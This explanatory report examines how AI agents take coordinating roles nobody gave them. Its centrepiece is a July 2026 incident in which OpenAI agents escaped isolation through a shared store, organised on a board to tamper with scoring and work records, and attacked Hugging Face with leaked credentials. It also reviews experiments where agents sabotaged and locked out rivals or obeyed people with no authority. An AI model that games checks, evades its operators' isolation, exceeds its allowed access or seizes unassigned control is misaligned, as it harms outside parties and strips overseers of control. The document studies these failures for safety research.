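A new agent may know nothing about the project beyond its briefing. Suppose agents A and B favour one of two database libraries, while C, D and E favour the other. If two new agents learn about the libraries from A, their votes can turn A's two-to-three loss into a four-to-three win.

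Freeman described recruitment as one of the most successful ways for an informal elite to keep its position. The elite's members looked for women who would "fit in", and judged them by background, personality and free time rather than competence. They could only hope that a recruit would come to share their views, whereas an agent that starts another agent can write its own views into the new agent's instructions.

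### What the moves leave behind

Agents work through messages and files, so an investigator can reconstruct much of this afterwards. It is harder to reconstruct what did not happen.

| Move | Visible trace | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handing out tasks | Messages that name an agent and a job, and the agent then starting it | Tasks that nobody listed |
| Claiming ownership | A name on a file, and requests to that agent before changes | Changes that others decided not to attempt |
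| Keeping the only full record | A file that one agent edits, and questions sent to that agent | Decisions that it never wrote down |
| Summarising | Differences between the reports and the summary | Whether anyone read the reports |
| Defining formats and names | The first use of a form or label, and later copies | Objections that did not fit the form |
| Ordering the agenda | The sequence of votes or tasks | The result under another order |
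| Treating silence as consent | A proposal with a deadline and no replies | Whether the others agreed or had not read it |
| Choosing who joins | Invitations and starting instructions | Agents that nobody invited |

### How one move leads to the next

At first, each of the five agents has information mainly about its own task. After A assigns the work, the others report to A because A will decide what comes next. A then has the status of all five tasks, while B, C, D and E each still have the status of only one. D would have to collect four reports to draw up an equally good task list. Asking A what to do next is therefore usually the best option, even for an agent that isn't trying to put A in charge.

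Receiving the reports makes the other moves easy for A. It naturally chooses the reports' format and summarises them, then turns the undecided points into an agenda. Agents that have read only the summary have few grounds for objecting before A's deadline. When a new agent joins, A's record is the obvious thing to give it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, A's knowledge grows while the other agents have less and less reason to find things out for themselves.

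This makes the role hard to take back. Freeman observed that a group has no procedure for removing power that it never gave. Informal leaders often behave responsibly because they want to keep their influence, but the group cannot make them. The booking company can always switch A off, but if A has the only full record, the other agents may not know which changes are safe to merge.

The same process can also overload the agent at the centre. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents combine information spread among them, counted an agent as an emergent leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On the hardest tasks, groups with such a leader never succeeded, while groups without one succeeded 33.3% of the time. The paper suggests that the agent collecting everyone's data could not handle the volume. Groups already in trouble may instead have turned to one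 agent for help. An agent can also receive many messages without deciding anything, so the result is better evidence about bottlenecks than about control.

The other agents may start to work around A if they notice that it is overloaded, but if they keep waiting for its approval, A can stay in control of the project even though it is barely moving.

### Where the comparison with people is weak

Bachrach and Baratz would probably deny that A has power. By their definition, A has power over B only if B wants something different from what A wants and gives in because it fears a penalty. They imagine a sentry who points a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man is a soldier who routinely obeys sentries, the gun makes no difference and the sentry has exercised no power. Agents B to E are much like that soldier. They follow A's list because they normally follow sensible lists,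 and A can threaten them with little more than withholding a tick.

The company should still worry, because the soldier would presumably have walked on if the sentry had waved him through. The soldier's action depends on what the sentry wants, whether or not the soldier is afraid. De facto control is therefore broader than power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, and their account of threats explains little about how agents gain it.

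Freeman's explanation of who rises does not carry over well to AI agents either. Her elites grew out of friendships, and joining one took hours that a woman with a full-time job did not have. Copies of one model have no earlier friendships or outside jobs, and they all share the same background. They may also arrive at the same rules without a leader. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two incidents involving OpenAI agents with research on how people organise in disasters. In the July incident, several agents independently invented the same way of addressing messages. Simon notes that shared training or similar instructions could explain this. So even if every agent uses the same format as one particular agent, they may not have copied it from that agent.

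People in a group also know who is speaking. At first, anyone could post on the agents' message board under any name, and some agents impersonated others until a few began to sign their messages cryptographically. Lewin could find out who controlled the shopping by asking, but in a group of agents, the name on the task list may not belong to the agent that wrote it.

Finally, Freeman's groups had months or years to settle into habits, while many groups of agents disband when their runs end. Simon accepts that some agents came to direct others in July 2026, but finds no evidence of stable rank, enforceable commands, or control over resources. The agents often followed shared conventions, but at other times fought and overwrote each other's work.

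## How did one agent come to direct others in the July 2026 OpenAI incident?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments to the others, although nobody at OpenAI had put it in charge. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, traced its role through the agents' messages and private reasoning. Their account is the most detailed public record of how an agent became a coordinator.

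### Impossible tasks and a shared store

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises. Each exercise asks an agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called the flag. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible to solve this way, because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, each in its own closed environment, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. Roughly 95% of the agents in the incident ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

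Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. All of them fetched software from the same internal store, where some noticed traces of other agents and found that they could leave short messages. According to OpenAI, agents in training had already passed messages through the store in May, and the research model's training overlapped with that period. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased the old messages but not whatever the model had learned from using them.

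### The agent that started the board

At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. It took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board. Other agents had started a different board five hours earlier, but it never became nearly as popular.

PHASEONE10841 began its message with "zz", which put it at the top of the store's listing, and the other agents did the same from then on. Setting a format can give an agent influence, but PHASEONE10841 doesn't seem to have noticed that it had set one. It reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

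Within an hour, another agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task, and an agent whose task was solvable confirmed that the method gave the right answer. All of them could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness, though OpenAI ran no such check. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected to fail even if they later produced it in a legitimate-looking way.

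Most of the research that PHASEONE[big] went on to organise was meant to get around this check, which did not exist.

### The handover

PHASEONE[big] arrived on the morning of July 9, about ten hours after the first message. (OpenAI had part of this agent's name removed from the published report, and "[big]" replaces the missing part.) It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. It asked PHASEONE10841 for its full notes and promised credit and collaboration in return.

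PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer, PHASEONE[big], "can take over research", and posted a file of its findings and the projects under way. PHASEONE[big] was pleased with the notes. It thought of PHASEONE10841 as its predecessor and decided it did not need to repeat one piece of work that the notes described as done. A message that called the scoring "STRICT_CAUSAL" also passed the mistaken belief about the scorer to PHASEONE[big].

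Nobody with authority had given PHASEONE10841 a position to pass on. Agent A on the booking website needed several days to become the best-informed member of its group. PHASEONE[big] came close to that with one request, and its budget gave it time to use what it had learned. The handover also made sense for PHASEONE10841, because its own budget was running out and a successor with the same task could continue the work.

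### Assignments, owners and recruiters

PHASEONE[big] began dividing up work a little over an hour after it introduced itself. At 09:41 it suggested that another agent take one part of a line of research while PHASEONE[big] took the rest, to avoid duplicating work. Forty minutes later it asked a third agent to "please take" a further part and report back. By 13:00 it had sent 31 assignments.

The agent worded its requests politely, and its stated reason for coordinating the others was an ordinary one, to avoid duplicated work. It reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", and decided to build a way of delegating work and "not own everything". It asked other agents to explore three broad approaches to getting a cheated flag accepted: replacing the target programs, tampering with the record of an agent's work, and tampering with the scoring. Agents that accepted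 an assignment often passed parts of it on to others.

For some projects PHASEONE[big] named an owner, which then ran the project and found its own helpers. The aim of one such project was to find out how the scoring worked. On July 9, an agent called 49903 had proposed that agents about to submit their answers could leave something behind to report on the scorer. Doing this could make the submitting agent fail its task, and the information would arrive too late for that agent to use. Several agents tried it that morning, and then interest mostly faded.

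PHASEONE[big] read the early reports and made the project a priority. It assigned 33340B and OUR50414, and later 36861, to continue the research, and told them to recruit agents that had little budget left. The attempts on July 10 failed. Early on July 11, a recruit called URI23816B, using suggestions and files from perhaps a dozen other agents, reported the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Meanwhile, 49903 had prepared a riskier experiment of its own but abandoned it minutes before submitting it.

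Some recruiters put heavy pressure on other agents. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and then asked for two more hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. This argument relied on the mistake about the scorer, so KAM1196A did have something to lose. KAM1196A reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It apparently ran the experiment, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

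An agent could push another into such a risk without PHASEONE[big]'s backing. On the morning of July 9, an agent called 62370 urged 53927 to try an action that might permanently crash 53927, and promised that the others would watch the board. 53927 agreed, announced the test and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

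By then the agents were also developing rules for things they shared. An *owner* decided who could use a shared resource or change a shared file. Agents used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone for now, GO to tell them to proceed, STOP to tell them to break off, and VETO to reject a posted plan. Cotra explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* interview that agents could get in each other's way if too many used the same route into Hugging Face at once, so coordinators told some to hold and others to go. She said agents mostly obeyed.

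These messages were a small part of the traffic. Wijk and colleagues sorted about 70,000 messages, excluding files, by how they began. Around 3,800, or 5%, were plans, claims, assignments, holds, vetoes and similar messages, while more than half shared information or ideas. The true figure is probably higher, because this method would miss assignments placed inside ordinary replies.

In one team, only one agent, the owner, was supposed to write to a particular shared file. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate with a backup copy wondered, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" Some of the team had wanted to wait, but the teammate judged that the consensus was to go ahead. It decided to announce a countdown, as another member had done in a similar case. Nobody vetoed, so it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for the "takeover"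 and apparently let the teammate take over writing to the file.

Here, the teammate was fairly careful in treating silence as consent, because it had tried to reach a decision first and the others had a chance to object. Another agent posted a riskier proposal and said it would proceed unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied in time, and it went ahead. With so little time to object, the lack of a veto is almost no evidence of what the others wanted.

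A veto could work even if it came from an agent with no special position. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Agent 38148c vetoed the plan because it would involve deceiving or bothering a real person outside the test. The first agent concluded, "Clear VETO, do not email." 38148c was not generally cautious, since it had found the login details that the agents used against Hugging Face.

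Some agents also took the absence of a HOLD as permission. One that had obtained access to a cloud service reasoned that it was free to look around because there were no holds on the service and the board had not prohibited its use. An agent could even let another agent's message override its own judgement. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* (Rao, 2026) retells a case from OpenAI's report in which an agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and harmful. Then another agent, which had no more right to authorise the attack than the first, posted GO with a deadline. The first agent reasoned that "GO authorization" had arrived, and proceeded.

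Nothing enforced these rules. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to respect it anyway. Another found that someone had changed shared code during its HOLD, and planned to reverse the change and post a VETO. An owner was therefore a gatekeeper only for agents that accepted the rules, and could lose that role without being formally removed.

On July 13, after an agent had accidentally posted as someone else and set off an unwanted response, an agent called CDA23 began to sign its messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues believe it did so largely to let agents prove who had issued a HOLD, GO or VETO. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23. A signature proved only that a message came from the agent that had claimed the name, not that the agent had any authority. At least one agent acted on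 a signed message without checking the signature.

### How far did PHASEONE[big] control the others?

PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was close to 20% on July 9, its busiest day, and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, as PHASEONE[big] became less active and other coordinators took over. These figures are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to compare two ways of deciding what counted as an assignment.

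PHASEONE[big]'s work reached more agents than this suggests. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents. An agent can reach this many others because recipients pass work on. If it assigns work to ten agents and each passes part of it to two more, it has reached 30 agents while sending only ten messages itself.

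But an agent that received an assignment may have ignored it or been about to do the same work anyway. The record allows only rough versions of the counterfactual test.

The scoring project is the best evidence that PHASEONE[big] made a difference. The work had nearly stopped when PHASEONE[big] decided that it mattered, and agents then spent two days on it and got a result. Other agents might eventually have revived it, since new ones kept arriving, but the project appears to have depended on that decision.

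PHASEONE[big] achieved much less when it intervened in another project. The agents' environments sometimes reset without warning, and many agents aimed to predict or trigger these resets. PHASEONE[big] appointed an agent called US58 as the project's owner, but US58 made little progress, and the agents did not anticipate large waves of resets around midnight on July 11. Several agents responded by starting to build automatic monitoring, and one called NEWSIG got a system working.

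PHASEONE[big] also had a different top priority from the other agents. Because it was poisoned, it had a particular interest in altering the record of its work. More than 15% of its assignments went to projects of that kind, compared with a somewhat smaller share of the board's overall activity. We would expect this difference if PHASEONE[big] influenced the group without setting the group's priorities.

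Much of the remaining agreement was luck in Barry's sense. Most agents on the board had impossible tasks and believed in the same scorer, and many were already working on these projects before PHASEONE[big] assigned anyone to them. PHASEONE[big] helped decide who did what, but the agents would probably have tried to fool the scorer without it.

PHASEONE[big] also couldn't block other agents. Any agent could read the board, post on it and start a project, and unlike agent A on the booking website, PHASEONE[big] had no tick to withhold. Agents could also influence each other just by sharing something that worked. When Wijk and colleagues ranked messages by how much they changed what their readers did, the highest-ranked post was a bundle of code from the afternoon of July 9. In another project, at least three agents seem to have got a technique working before the agent GSTX[big] did. But GSTX[big]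 posted code that others could easily run, and its version was the one that spread.

### The attack had other coordinators

The search for access to Hugging Face began on the morning of July 9, when PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone could get into a restricted dataset there. It had not yet handed over its notes. Some agents took up the search, and the next day 38148c found working login details exposed on the internet and posted them. An agent called MARB051 had probably given 38148c the job. PHASEONE[big] had not made the search a priority.

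Early on July 11, 38148c found a way to obtain data from inside Hugging Face. Another agent repeated the result and published it. MARB051 dropped its earlier project, posted an alert and created a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents then left other projects, including those PHASEONE[big] had been building up for two days, to join. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

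JAN183411, the best-known coordinator of the attack, seems to have organised a group of agents that had mostly formed already. Agents joined fastest between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC, but JAN183411 made its own breakthrough at around 16:00 and became important soon afterwards. With an agent named LILY and some others, it assigned agents to different parts of the attack, which they called "lanes".

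The agents' own reasoning also suggests that few of them joined because another agent told them to. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour and tag every motive each agent expressed:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
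| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully. The table could also understate indirect influence. Lukes and Haglund warn that the powerful may shape what others want, and an agent that joined to learn about the scorer may have picked up that interest from a project PHASEONE[big] had promoted. However, agents were worrying about the scorer before PHASEONE[big] arrived, so this influence can explain only part of the 97.

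PHASEONE[big] did send some assignments once the attack was under way. It asked other agents to look for any connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest. Its transcript ends shortly afterwards. JAN183411 and the others continued without it.

Popular accounts have tended to give the story a single leader. Rodriguez calls PHASEONE10841 "basically the ringleader" of the attack. It did found the board and start the search for access, but there is no sign that it ran the attack two days later. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes PHASEONE[big] as the "new boss" in a "sprawling hierarchy". That fits the scoring project, where PHASEONE[big] chose owners and the owners recruited others. It fits the board as a whole much less well, because the coordinating role passed between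 several agents in a few days:

| Agent | Main period | What it did for the group | Likely source of its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | July 8–9 | Started the board and the search for access to Hugging Face | It posted first |
| PHASEONE[big] | July 9–11 | Assigned research and appointed owners and recruiters | Its predecessor's notes and a large budget |
| MARB051 | July 11 | Raised the alarm about a new opportunity and set up a place to organise | It reacted early to another agent's discovery |
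| JAN183411 | July 11 | Divided the attack into lanes, with LILY and others | It made a breakthrough |
| CDA23 | July 13 | Coordinated agents that were still active and introduced signatures | Many earlier coordinators had gone |

The last change came at around 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. They included all eleven agents that the AI analysts had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The drop doesn't clearly show how much the group needed its coordinators, because the group lost many ordinary members at the same time and the attack had not been producing what the agents were trying to get.

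### An open role that its operator did not know about

PHASEONE[big] assigned work to the other agents openly, signing its assignments with its name and posting them on a board that all of them could read. OpenAI did not know about this arrangement and detected suspicious activity only on July 19, a week after the main coordinators of the attack had stopped.

Even people looking at the messages could miss the coordinator. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of some large project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI, when they had far more complete data. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, recalled that the team reached a decent understanding of several key parts of the story only on the last day of that visit. The assignments were already in the data, but recognising the coordinator meant connecting hundreds of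 short messages to the agent that wrote them and to the agents that acted on them.

This was role seizure because OpenAI had authorised neither the group nor a coordinator for it. However, PHASEONE[big] seems to have been pursuing a passing score rather than power for its own sake.

### Six days on site

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI alone set the dates. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, so they could not trace the board's earlier versions or what happened after the attack. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, in which an agent discusses instructions from another agent and describes that agent as coordinating. PHASEONE[big] may therefore have had predecessors that nobody outside OpenAI has been able to study.

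OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. According to the published version, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. OpenAI withheld the size of PHASEONE[big]'s budget, which PHASEONE10841 gave as its main reason for handing over its work. It also allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' private reasoning, so the report paraphrases many others.

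The investigators were not paid for the work, but OpenAI gave them computing credits worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that they had an interest in keeping AI companies willing to invite outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

By the third visit, the investigators had nearly complete data. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages and could link 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. Reading everything was harder, because there were about 1,300 transcripts and many were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Some agents in the incident had run on the same model.

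These AI analysts missed data, made things up and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysts' summaries may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The team had the analysts search every transcript for team structures and coordination, but ran out of time to read much of what the analysts found.

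Rao also questions whether the agents' language shows that they were organised. They spoke of teams, owners and authorisation, but a model that has read a great deal about human organisations can easily produce such language even when no organisation exists. Rao suggests changing what an agent writes, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its later actions change. Some of the agents' words passed a weaker version of this test, since one agent dropped its plan to send an email after reading "VETO".

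The same experiment, restarting the group and giving PHASEONE[big] a different aim, would help to settle how much it controlled. But the investigators never had access to the research model behind most of the agents. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers can no longer use it either.

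## What have experiments and long-running trials shown about agents taking roles they were not given?

PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator in an unplanned incident that nobody can repeat with different agents. In experiments, researchers can assign each agent a role, repeat the run and record which agents act outside their roles. Few researchers have studied role seizure directly, so most of the evidence comes from work on related questions, such as why groups of agents fail at their tasks and what agents do when their instructions conflict.

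### Stepping outside an assigned role

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,642 records of agent groups working on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The groups ran on seven frameworks (ready-made programs for running several agents together), mostly with GPT-4o and other models of that period. Six experts read about 150 of the records and sorted the failures into 14 types, and an AI annotator then labelled the full set. One type is disobeying the role specification, which means an agent fails to keep to the responsibilities and limits of its role and may end up behaving like another agent.

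The main example comes from ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive (CEO), the chief product officer (CPO), programmers and testers. The CPO sometimes made a decision that belonged to its superior, the CEO, by ending their discussion before they had dealt with all the customer's requirements.

The software allowed this because either party to a ChatDev discussion can end it by writing an agreed marker. The CEO's original instructions did not specify who had the final say, so only the job titles implied that the CPO should defer to the CEO.

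Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role descriptions so that only the superior could close a discussion. ChatDev then produced working programs for 11 of 32 tasks, up from 8 (34.4%, up from 25%). The new descriptions also told the tester to look harder for special cases, which may explain part of the gain. On a standard programming test, the score rose only from 89.6% to 90.3%.

Disobeying the role specification made up 1.5% of the failures. (The published percentages for the 14 types add up to 100, so they are shares of recorded failures, not of runs.) Needless repetition of finished steps was ten times as common. *Maat* (2026), which matches its own safeguards to these failure types, omits the frequencies of individual types because they differ between revisions. Compared with human experts, the annotator missed 23% of the failures, and about one in six of its labels was wrong. It is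 safer to call disobeying the role specification rare than to rely on the exact figure.

How often agents disobeyed their roles varied by model. An agent did so in 45 of 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, but in only 4 with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The CodeLlama agents also lost track of earlier conversation in 46 runs and repeated steps in 97. An agent that loses track like this will also forget its role, so many of the 45 cases were probably accidental.

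Some agents in the collection overstepped their roles without affecting anyone. HyperAgent, a framework for repairing software, has a planner that instructs several specialists, including a navigator that finds the relevant code. One navigator went beyond its role by also working out a possible repair, but it did not tell the planner and gained no control. The 1.5% therefore includes harmless cases, and it would exclude agent A on the booking website, because A had no assigned role to disobey.

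### Appointed leads that asked nobody

More recent models often make little use of the authority they have. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, using models including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had documents the others could not see. In the largest set of scenarios, a lead agent had to prepare a legal document with two to four specialists, and only the lead could submit it.

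Leads were very well placed to control the result, yet they often contacted no other agents, even though a directory listed them. Whether they wrote to the specialists depended mainly on whether the task description named the documents the specialists held. One lead dismissed the others as "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". Another reported that it had not received an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that had it.

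Agents that did delegate often changed the instructions they passed on. They dropped a price ceiling or an approval step, much as the orchestrator of the refund feature could drop the $500 condition. Shekkizhar and colleagues classify this as a delegation failure. The agent that receives the altered instruction cannot tell whether the change was careless or deliberate.

The agents also did not check one another's factual claims against a source in any of the runs. One agent said it had no access to the web because its browser was switched off, though it could have fetched pages from the command line. When an agent makes such a claim, the others tend to accept it and stop trying. An agent could steer a group like this with a single false report, without taking any role.

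Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to diagnose failures, so the runs don't show how common those failures are in ordinary use. The agents also had no shared board for a task list, so none of them could have done what A did.

### Groups that start without ranks

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) tested whether leaders appear when nobody appoints one. Seven different models were put in a group chat and given a project to plan, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a three-month deadline. Each agent's instructions contained only its own name and the names of the others. The agents wrote 13,786 messages over 208 runs, in 12 versions of the experiment. Two AI judges labelled every message for several behaviours, including assigning a task to another named agent.

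Some agents assigned tasks significantly more often than others, and much of the difference seems to come from the models themselves. El Kandoussi compared agents by how often each showed five of the behaviours, using a similarity scale where 1 means an identical mix. The average similarity was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of one model. In a mixed group, the model with the strongest tendency to assign tasks may therefore be the most likely to end up coordinating, regardless of its other merits.

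El Kandoussi also ran the agents alone, found that they assigned no tasks, and concluded that the behaviour emerges from the group. But an agent running alone has no other agent to assign tasks to, so this result was almost inevitable.

A better sign that agents respond to a vacancy came from an eighth member of the chat, which was meant to fail. Its provider had withdrawn the model, so it produced only error notices. Other agents reacted in 6 of the 21 runs of the basic version. They noted its absence eight times, took over its work twice, and divided its work among the others three times. An agent that redistributes a missing agent's tasks is coordinating, at least briefly, and in this case it had a good reason to.

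All of these agents only talked. None could build the app, so an assignment could not change what anyone did.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village in which assignments could have an effect. They tested whether agents would reproduce a pattern that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, where obligations weaken with social distance. Twelve of the 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, belonged to two families of six, and the rest had no family. In each of 30 rounds, the agents made speeches and proposed how others should divide their labour between three goods, and then each agent decided for itself. Ji and colleagues ran the simulation five times with equal skills and five times with different ones.

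Ji and colleagues scored each agent's authority by how closely other agents' actions matched what it had proposed to them. The scores stayed unequal to the end. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, while wealth and the complexity of their speeches made no clear difference. When the researchers removed proposals and speeches from their statistical model, the share of variation it explained fell from about 70% to 11%. Agents that did much of the coordination did not necessarily gain lasting authority, which fits the idea that setting the agenda gives an agent an advantage without requiring much work.

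The score is a weak measure of control, however. An agent that made no proposals to others got zero by definition, which builds part of the link into the measure. A proposal can also match what someone does without influencing it. The villagers soon settled into specialities, so an agent that told a specialist to carry on would score well. Dahl gives the similar example of a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right, which they would do anyway.

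The comparison between models also needs checking. Ji and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and reported similar ranks. But the published results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini are identical on four measures, some to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different models.

The villagers repeated the same kind of job for 30 rounds, which may have helped the ranks last. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, self-organising agents changed roles as the task changed, and a measure of role stability was close to zero.

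Outside the laboratory, the longest-running example is the AI Village, a public trial in which agents share a group chat, email and documents while pursuing a common goal. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The trial began with four agents running two hours a day and grew to 27 running eight hours a day. In October 2025, Carrigan watched the seven agents then in the trial build personal websites (*When LLMs help each other*, 2025). The Claude agents finished quickly and spent the remaining time helping the agents that were struggling.

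A helper learns what everyone is working on and where they are stuck, which is how A's rise began. But Carrigan doesn't describe the Claude agents giving orders, and thinks it would be an exaggeration to infer a sociology of machines from the Village. The Village is a single group whose goals and members keep changing, with no second group for comparison.

### Taking instructions from the wrong person

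An agent can also lose control of its own work to someone with no authority over it. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty researchers in February 2026 to spend two weeks trying to break six working agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own email account, files and chat access. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also message it.

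A researcher called Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but Natalie kept pressing. Eventually Ash offered to reset its email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked, although she had no right to authorise the reset. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

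Such influence could last because of how these agents stored their instructions. Their operating rules were text files that the software added to the model's input on every turn, and the agents could edit these files during a conversation. Someone who talked an agent into changing a rule would affect what it did from then on, without sending another message. If several agents read their rules from one shared file, anyone who could change that file would have the same influence over all of them.

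Shapira and colleagues also report impersonation and agents that passed unsafe practices on to other agents. They wanted to show that such failures can happen, not measure how often, and they left out security measures that the agent software's developers recommend. Most of the influence came from people, so these cases are closer to hijacking than to role seizure.

The agents rarely took the initiative. The software let them schedule their own work, but they seldom did so unless their owner told them to. Ash had instructions to act autonomously but still kept asking for directions.

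### Three agents and one codebase

Agents behaved very differently when other agents obstructed their task. In Anthropic's experiment, three agents were rewriting one program in different languages. Each had a legitimate instruction from its user, but none had the right to decide the program's final language. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for the others' programs and shut them down. One agent on Opus 4.6, assigned the language Rust, planned to make its version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's script would leave it alone. An agent on Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed it against an "infinite deploy war" that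 would make the system unusable. Agent A could have given much the same reason for its "ready to merge" column, since both actions could be defended as ways to end a mess that hurts everyone.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. The other settlements were truces. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours. In some of their truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

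Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating with them, so the stronger models were not simply more peaceful. In some of those runs, the agents reversed the lockout and then agreed on a truce. The tally counts these runs as truces but doesn't show whether the terms still favoured the agent that had imposed the lockout.

The runs that ended by force are the best experimental evidence of de facto control in these studies. The three agents were copies of one model, so the winner preferred its language only because its instructions named that language. If the instructions had named a different one, the program would presumably have ended up in that language. The contests that some Mythos 5 agents held are harder to judge, because Rust programs usually run fast and Rust might have won a performance contest whoever had proposed it.

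The experiment made some kind of conflict likely, because the three instructions were incompatible, the agents had administrator rights, and nobody was there to settle disputes. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, but tested only its own models.

### What the researchers supplied and what the agents added

Nobody in these studies told an agent to take over. But all of the researchers supplied something that made certain roles easier to slip into:

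| Study | What the set-up supplied | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Job titles that implied an order of rank | Acts outside those jobs, many of them probably lapses |
| El Kandoussi | A name, a list of colleagues and a project | Unequal habits of handing out tasks |
| Ji and colleagues | Families, and a step for proposing what others should do | Large differences in who proposed and whose proposals matched |
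| Shapira and colleagues | People who were trying to mislead the agents | Obedience to the wrong person |
| Anthropic | Incompatible instructions and administrator rights | Sabotage, lockouts, truces and contests |

The village simulation prompted its agents most heavily. It told each agent that it was "a strategic social agent", gave it a record of allies and adversaries, and asked which agents it would target next. Agents also had to rate how far each action was an attempt to command. When Ji and colleagues removed the parts that handled emotion, moral judgement and social identity, the average authority score fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% with Gemini, but specialisation hardly changed. Much of the villagers' political behaviour therefore came from the prompt, though their division of labour may come from the model.

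When El Kandoussi deleted both lines of the instructions, the agents' profiles became about as similar as those of identical copies, with a similarity of 0.89. Deleting only the list of colleagues changed nothing, and deleting only the agent's own name had no clear effect. One line that placed the agent in a group seems to have been enough to make the profiles differ.

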